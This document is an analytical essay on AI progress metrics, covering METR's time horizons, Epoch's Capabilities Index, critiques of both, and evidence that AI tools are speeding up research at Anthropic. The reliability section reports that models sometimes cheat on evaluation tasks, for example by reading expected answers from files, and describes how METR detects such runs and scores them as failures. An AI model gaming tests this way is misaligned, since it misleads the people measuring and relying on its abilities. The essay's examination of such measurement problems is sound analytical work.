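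METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it doesn't. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

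GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the newer suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour by February 2025. Much of that climb crossed the flat region, where a fairly small gain in ability could produce a large gain in minutes. This probably contributed to the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024. It doesn't explain later growth, because every record since early 2025 lies above the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the usual straight-line assumption did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

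### The critics' case about too few tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about the future of AI, and about which company was ahead, from a very small sample. For most of 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

The objection is correct for single models. With a success rate of 50% on 14 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 14), or about 13 percentage points. On GPT-5's curve, the success rate rises by about that much when tasks are half as long. The full calculation is more precise because it also uses shorter and longer tasks. But with so few tasks in the range, a developer could noticeably raise its model's horizon by training on similar ones.

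The critic could count the tasks because METR had published their lengths, and METR's interval for GPT-5 already allowed for an error of about a factor of two in either direction. METR then enlarged the suite, but models improved so quickly that it was soon short of tasks lasting a day or more, rather than tasks lasting a few hours. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the enlarged suite was nearly saturated too.

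The trend is more reliable than any single data point because it uses many models and tasks of many lengths. Errors from small samples are too small to explain a rise from two seconds to several hours, but they can easily change the estimated doubling time from four months to five, or make one company's model look better than another's.

Another criticism is about what people infer from the measurements, rather than the measurements themselves. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart. METR never presented its suite as a sample of ordinary jobs, but many readers have treated it as one.

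### Reliability and cheating

A 50% chance of success is too low for most uses, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to people who depend on the result. It is also much shorter. In August 2025, GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, up almost half from o3's 1 hour 32 minutes, but the 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. The ratio is about 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. Newer models may be more uneven, completing some day-long tasks while failing about one in five hour-long ones.

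METR's curve-fitting method could also produce part of this gap. METR estimates a separate slope b for each model, and it had few hard tasks for estimating Opus 4.6's slope. An alternative from METR's research notes gives every model the same slope, which fixes the ratio between the two horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. That weakens the case for a growing gap, but the 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon under either version.

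Cheating, such as reading the expected answer from a file, is another source of uncertainty. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, has several people review them, and scores confirmed cheating as failure.

These decisions can change a horizon considerably. Suppose a model with GPT-5's curve succeeds honestly in 50% of runs on tasks near its horizon and cheats in another 10%. Counting the cheating as success would raise its score to 60%, and if the whole curve shifted to match, its horizon would grow from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 45 minutes. METR is right not to count such runs, since a user who wanted the work done would be no better off. But *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Scoring that run as zero understates the model's ability, and models that cheat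 more often get lower horizons for reasons that have little to do with task difficulty.

### Whether a month-long task is one task

Under METR's definition, a task should be work that nobody can easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Agents did the Bun port as thousands of shorter jobs, so it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 had a horizon of several thousand hours.

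Cotra argues that this rule becomes hard to apply as tasks get longer. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and several people can't usefully share the work because each step depends on the result of the last. Writing a simple browser game takes a day and is awkward to divide. A month-long project often goes faster with a written design and several people working on separate parts, and almost any project that needs years of work has to be divided.

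If that is right, there may be few true month-long tasks to put in a test. Agents that could reliably finish two-week tasks might then manage projects of any size, with some assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of the whole that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months.

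The difficulty affects how far anyone can extend the trend. Cotra thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a compiler, when the best model's horizon on METR's suite was 12 hours. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need, since a team can split up the easily divided parts, and the time still needed is closer to the real difficulty. By that measure, the Bun port would have been a much shorter task, because much of it was translating separate files.

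### Other tests of the pace

To check whether the trend depended on its choice of tasks, METR looked at nine other benchmarks in July 2025, covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The rates of improvement were generally similar to its original seven-month doubling time, but the horizons themselves differed widely between fields. The study predates the faster doubling times, so it doesn't show whether the other fields sped up too.

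*WeirdML time horizons* applies METR's method to a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems and finds that a single curve fits the progress of models from June 2023 to February 2026 well. Its human times are language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help. METR mostly measured how long people took, but it let them use language models on some of its machine-learning research tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter. The two sets of horizons are therefore not comparable in hours, but the steady growth in both mildly supports METR's trend.

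EdgeBench, published in July 2026, measures how fast agents learn, and by its measure learning speed doubled about every three months. That is close to METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, but the match may be a coincidence, because an agent that learns twice as fast won't necessarily finish tasks twice as long.

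## The Epoch Capabilities Index: did progress speed up in 2024?

METR builds its own tasks and times people on them, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines existing scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Many of these benchmarks are in mathematics, which METR's suite hardly covers. These differences make the ECI useful for checking whether progress sped up around 2024, as the growth of time horizons suggests. It probably did, but the size and cause of the change are less certain than the headline figures suggest.

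### Merging many tests into one scale

The index gives each model a capability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a. The formula is

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

In an invented example, two tests each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability must be 10 points above the easy test's difficulty, and since σ(−1) = 0.27, it must be 10 points below the hard test's, so the tests are 20 points apart in difficulty. Model B comes out two years later, when nobody uses the easy test any more, and scores 50% on the hard one.

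| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | 10 points below the hard test |
| Model B | 88% (predicted) | 50% | level with the hard test |

B is 10 points more capable than A, and the formula predicts that B would have scored σ(2) = 88% on the test it did not take.

Longer chains work the same way. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model, solved 54% of the school math problems in GSM8K, and GPT-5 solved 27% of the very hard problems in FrontierMath. GPT-4 helps connect these two results because it scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock AIME exam, on which GPT-5 scored 91%.

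Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's capability | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The steeper test is better at separating models near its difficulty level, but it barely separates models far from that level. By the formula, a model with an index score of 120 would score about 12% on WeirdML and under 1% on ARC-AGI.

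A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. An earlier version of the index covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks but had only 1,123 results, an average of fewer than eight per model. Epoch now leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the bottom or top of a benchmark's range don't help much in estimating a model's capability.

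The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the roughly straight rise over time that Ho and colleagues found when they introduced the method isn't built into it. Google DeepMind paid for that study, and some of its safety researchers worked on it, but the index belongs to Epoch.

### What a point means

Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. On any one test, each point multiplies the odds of success by e^a, where a depends on the test. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

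Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives another conversion, in which a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new. Epoch has measured a pace of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which converts to one doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's estimate for models since 2023. The match is only limited confirmation, because the conversion presumably came from many of the same models as METR's estimate.

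A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Developers can also train specifically for popular benchmarks, which would inflate the index. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. This reduces the effect of companies publishing only their best results, but it doesn't stop them from training for the tests. A high score also doesn't mean that a model would make a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch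 expects of its staff.

### Epoch's test of April 2026

With a ruler, anyone can find a bend in a cloud of points. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers tried to guard against this by making each candidate curve predict results it had not seen. They used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
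- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML

For each, they compared eight curves. One was a straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line with at most one bend. The other five steepened smoothly, ranging from a barely noticeable curve to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a specific date.

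For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error on models released over the next six months. They then added the next model to the fit and repeated the test, continuing until they ran out of data. A curve that fits noise in the earlier data does badly on this test. They also repeated the analysis with different selections of models, such as only record-setters or only the main numbered releases, and reached broadly the same conclusions.

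Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Several smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of how it sped up.

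The test unavoidably favors the pair of lines, because Epoch chose its candidates after seeing what happened. In a real forecast made in June 2024, nobody outside the companies could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released.

The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of one another. Developers trained models with more reinforcement learning, models wrote long chains of thought, and companies used more computation for each answer. The trend lines can't separate the effects of these changes.

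Of the four measures, only WeirdML was best fit by a single straight line. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. That would fit a wider worry that the other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real speedup.

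### Why the rates differ between Epoch's analyses

Epoch AI updated the calculation in September 2026. It found that scores rose 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and 6 points a year across the ten record-setters without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for the other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

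An earlier analysis by Epoch AI gave different figures:

| | Earlier analysis | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Shape | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
| Slower rate (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster rate (points a year) | 15.5 | 14 |

The faster rate differs between the two fits partly because a bent line can't jump, so it must rise more steeply to fit the sudden gain from reasoning models. This also explains why the earlier result put the bend on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If we extend the post-September line backwards, it crosses the pre-September line in February 2024. A single bent line has to turn somewhere near that crossing, even if the real change came in September.

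The two analyses give different slower rates mostly because they start at different dates. In the earlier analysis, Google's GLaM scored 109 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 126 fifteen months later, a rise of more than 13 points a year, which is nearly as fast as the recent pace. Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4, in February 2024, raised the record by less than one point. The September analysis starts with GPT-4, so it includes this flat period but not the earlier rise.

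One could therefore describe 2023 as a pause rather than 2024 as an acceleration. The early scores are too uncertain to show which description is right, since GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133. Epoch AI says its conclusions hardly change when it excludes models from before 2023, but this result only shows that the pace rose after the 2023 standstill.

The figure of 6 points a year also obscures a change among models without reasoning training. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in the September data, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 a year later, an 11-point gain. Some models in this group may have learned from solutions written by reasoning models, as DeepSeek-V3 did, and GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run. Reasoning training was probably the largest cause of the faster pace, but it looks like one of several.

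The statistical evidence for the bend is decent but not overwhelming. The earlier analysis had only 17 record-setting models. On the stricter of its two measures, which penalises a curve for extra flexibility, the data favoured a bend over a straight line by about 6 to 1. The new pace was 1.85 times the old, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

### How the trend has done since

Epoch AI also used its September line to forecast the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval. Such a forecast tests the line better than any fit to old data.

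At first, progress fell slightly behind the line. No model released in July or August beat the 162.5 points that Claude Fable 5 had scored in June, while the line climbed to 165. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, close to the line's 165 to 167.5 for September and October. The line's prediction for 9 November was about 168, with an interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter.

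That is at the top of the interval. If the trend hadn't changed, a record would land above the interval about one time in 20, so this is only a hint of faster progress. Part of the excess may come from Epoch recalculating every score as new results arrive. By November, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169. If the other top scores moved by a similar amount, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, well inside the interval. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

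### The argument that progress will flatten

Some researchers had expected a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a simple sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again towards a ceiling, to METR's horizons up to November 2025. Its midpoint, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing.

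Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason. It treats a model's horizon h as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × B(d) × (1 + γ₂ × R(d))

Here d is the release date, B is the quality of the base model and R is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. B and R each follow their own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

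Suppose the base model has levelled off at a horizon of 10 minutes, and γ₂ is 30. When R is 0.1, the horizon is 10 × (1 + 30 × 0.1) = 40 minutes. It is 160 minutes at the midpoint of the reasoning curve, where R is 0.5, and reaches its ceiling of 310 minutes when R is 1. The horizon therefore quadruples as R rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then less than doubles as R rises to 1.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, keeps growing roughly exponentially until the final one levels off. Someone who sees only the product could mistake a series of separate inventions for a law of growth. In their fit, the base-model curve passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve would pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

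Both forecasts have done badly. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best horizons around June 2025 were between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, so the simple curve had a ceiling of roughly 3.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't use, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks before the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours on METR's newer suite, and even the lower end of its wide interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

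If the base model had nearly levelled off by June 2026, the combined model allows at most about one more doubling after that. One doubling equals roughly 5 points by Epoch's conversion, which would raise the index from 162.5 to about 167.5. Fable 5.2 reached 174 within five months, or about 171 after the possible correction.

A weakness in the original fit helps explain this. Ge and colleagues compared curves by their squared errors in minutes. A curve that gives GPT-4 ten minutes instead of five is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 25 to the total, while a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188. The last few models therefore largely determined the result, and over such a short stretch almost any growth looks like part of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair, partly because their combined model had more adjustable parameters than METR's line.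 They said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile rather than make a rigorous forecast.

They were right on that narrower point. Their model predicts a plateau only if nobody finds another technology on the scale of reasoning, so its defenders could say, perhaps correctly, that somebody has. But unless they can name the new factor in advance, they can fit the model to any result afterwards and can't use it to predict when growth will stop.

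### Whether reinforcement learning would run out of room

Other forecasters also thought the fast growth was temporary, because they thought reinforcement learning would soon take up a large share of training compute. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the total. On this view, progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, and METR's doubling time would return to about seven months.

The arithmetic is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The best score on the index rose from about 2 points below Epoch's line in October 2025 to 1.6 points above it by April 2026, when, according to the argument, it should have begun to lag. METR's latest doubling time is still about 3.6 months.

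The forecast could still come true in 2027, but it left out that developers can also get more from each unit of compute, through better training tasks, better pretraining or, as Anthropic's case may show, AI help with the research itself. Even if progress slows, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven will have made horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

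### Whether the scale has equal units

A more basic objection, which one critic set out at length in August 2026, is that no scale of AI ability has equal units, so the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of scale. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the size of a point depends on the function σ, which Epoch chose because it is standard. Under σ, a rise from 50% to 73% on any test counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different function could fit the scores about as well but change the gaps between models.

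The size of a gain in METR's time horizons looks very different in hours than in doublings. The horizon rose from 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (in METR's later figures) to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That increase is larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it is a little over one doubling.

A more specific version of the objection is that the mix of benchmarks changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. The critic estimates that the newer tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If the top of the scale consists largely of such tests, it measures something closer to skill at long reasoning, and gains mainly in that skill will look like a general speed-up. METR's suite also switches from very short tasks to much longer ones at about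 the level that models reached in 2024, so the two measures could share a distortion. WeirdML, which uses one set of tasks throughout, shows no speed-up.

The claim that progress became 2.3 times faster (14 against 6) faces a strong objection, because that ratio depends on the scale's units. The claim that there was a jump is safer, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. OpenAI released o1 ten weeks before GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, and o1 still ranks above it. A different mix of tests might reverse that order.

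A scale doesn't need equal units to be useful for forecasting, as long as we can convert its points into something concrete. Epoch's prediction of 168 for November 2026 corresponds to about 86% on WeirdML, compared with 59% for GPT-5's 150 points. People can check the WeirdML prediction even if they reject the idea of general capability.

The most direct test for an artefact would be to refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before reasoning models. But many of those benchmarks were already too easy for the best models by the time reasoning models appeared. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K in 2023, which left little room for an acceleration to show.

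## Anthropic since late 2025: is AI speeding up its own development?

Epoch's index follows the best models from every company. Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI, to score its models, including some unreleased ones. Those scores have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. One possible cause is that Claude, which Anthropic's researchers now use for much of their work, is speeding up the development of its successors. Most of the public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

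### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on records and conversations.

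Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about its causes. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

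METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions.

### How much faster

METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of notes on LessWrong, puts the recent slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, so the earlier slope would have been about 15.

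The interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make the recent change in pace look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' high scores presumably make the tests look easier than they are, which understates Anthropic's gains, and 1.9 is the better estimate.

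As a rough check, Epoch's public scores rose by 8.5 to 11.5 points from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, depending on whether we adjust for Epoch's recalculation. That is 20 to 28 points a year, compared with 14 for the trend in record scores. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the direction agrees with METR's.

METR saw Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Developers increase training compute every year, so the old trend already includes the effect of that growth. Compute could explain a faster pace only if it had begun to grow faster.

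METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 would come from AI and 0.2 from everything else. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The 80% figure also applies only to the present. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named it among the biggest causes.

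Even if the 80% is right, Claude still needs people to improve it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw signs that it might soon. The claim is that human researchers using Claude make progress much faster than they used to.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If Claude has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The calculation has three steps:

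1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must supply the whole speed-up. Suppose that of every three units of earlier progress, two came from algorithms and one from compute. Doubling the total to six means getting five from algorithms, 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
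2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that only labour has sped up. The rate of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a rate 2 to 3 times as high takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which now happens sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary gain in labour is about tenfold.

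A tenfold gain here is larger than the gain from having ten times as many employees, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much useful work done as one person. It is as if each researcher did everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and meetings.

The result depends heavily on the first number. Keeping the two-thirds share for algorithms and the equal weights, and leaving out the third step, gives these figures for speed-ups in METR's range:

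| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4 times | 16 times |

Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold, but these reports are weak support. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey on how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

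Outside researchers had expected much less. Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claim that Claude Mythos Preview had done so. It judged it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic as much as if its technical employees did four hours of work in every hour, which is how it interpreted the claim. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the large gains in engineering speed made AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

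Cotra reasons through the same chain in reverse. If METR is right that progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason, researchers must have gained enormously from AI. Someone who finds a tenfold gain unbelievable can use the same arithmetic to doubt METR's estimate or to look for another cause.

### Compute for experiments

The second step assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably grew faster. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas worth testing, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments are a separate use. Tadepalli works with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

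software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where R&D compute is the compute used for experiments. Suppose better algorithms now arrive 2.5 times as fast. If compute for experiments hasn't responded, labour must have grown by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. If the company raised both inputs together, 2.5 times as much of each is enough.

Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents gives labour 55% and compute 45%. METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, so on this split AI's labour accounts for 44% of the speed-up and the extra compute for 36%.

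Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for what the company spent. The result also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. Anthropic has to find more chips or take them from training and from paying customers, so it may have bought less than the formula predicts, which would make AI's share higher. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because of Claude's help, METR could also fairly count the effect of that compute as due to AI. Whether the gains depend on extra compute matters more for predicting future progress, because a company that needs ever more compute for experiments can run short of it.

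Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the possible feedback loop into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson considers the evidence for the first link strong. On the second, he argues that doubling the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the view that a shortage of experiments makes extra labour nearly useless. That argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments also grew faster. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that AI research might not keep accelerating even if AI did all of it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

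### The same change, arriving later

A different explanation gives AI's help a much smaller role. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined each company's scores separately on Epoch's ordinary index. According to nostalgebraist, the doubling in the pace of record scores in 2024 came from OpenAI, which held the record for much of the following period. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic then caught up because it had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up.

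OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace of improvement once, but the record scores did not go through two doublings to rise at four times their original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup needs a new explanation, when it could have come from the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made about a year later.

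That argument is strong for late 2025, and METR partly concedes it, saying that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up then. It is less convincing for 2026 as a whole. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the change in late 2025 would have to be in the scale of its reinforcement learning, not its first use of the method. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, since a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. But METR saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and for training compute in each area, so it could have checked for such a shift, and it still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check because the figures are not public.

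The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI should speed up again. If large-scale reinforcement learning fully explains the speed-up, OpenAI has already had its own and should not get another. If AI helps with research, OpenAI should speed up a second time, since its staff also have strong coding agents.

There is some evidence of a second change at OpenAI. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The loss was measured before any reinforcement learning, so a shift to more reinforcement learning would not lower it directly.

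The result is evidence against a purely late arrival, but it doesn't show that AI's help was the cause. A much larger pretraining run or more code in the training text would also lower the loss, and the faster period lasts less than a year. We also can't convert a sevenfold change in the loss into a change in the pace of capability, because a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in what a model can do.

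Several other observations would help to decide:

- Anthropic could publish how much reinforcement learning went into each model. A large increase just before late 2025, followed by steady growth, would support the late-arrival account.
- If Anthropic's slope rises again without a new training method, AI's help becomes the more likely cause, because the help should grow as the models improve.
- Anthropic could give some research projects only older models, chosen at random, and compare how quickly they progress. This would measure AI's contribution directly, though a company racing its competitors may not want to slow any of its projects.

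A faster rise in Epoch's record scores wouldn't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic now holds the record, so the record should rise at Anthropic's pace either way.

### The jump to a larger class of model

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a class of models larger than Opus, previously its largest, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. A bigger model can raise scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards. Suppose a company's scores normally rise 15 points a year, and moving to a larger class adds 8 points once. Its scores rise 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, and 15 the year after. A straight line fitted to the first year would be steeper than usual, even though the underlying pace had not changed.

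In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a defensible reading of the public models alone, but says the unreleased models in METR's data contradict it because their results keep rising after Mythos Preview faster than the old trend would predict. Including these models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

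METR's graph may show both a jump and a faster slope. When dprkay had Claude redraw it with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. On this reading, the larger model class explains a good part of the apparent doubling, but scores are also rising faster. The graph has few points and wide margins of error, and dprkay tried several versions after seeing the data, so 1.63 is only a plausible estimate.

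The Opus models make the results harder to interpret. dprkay's line for models outside the Mythos class rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones for long. They may be catching up by learning from text that Mythos generated, which would give them another temporary boost.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

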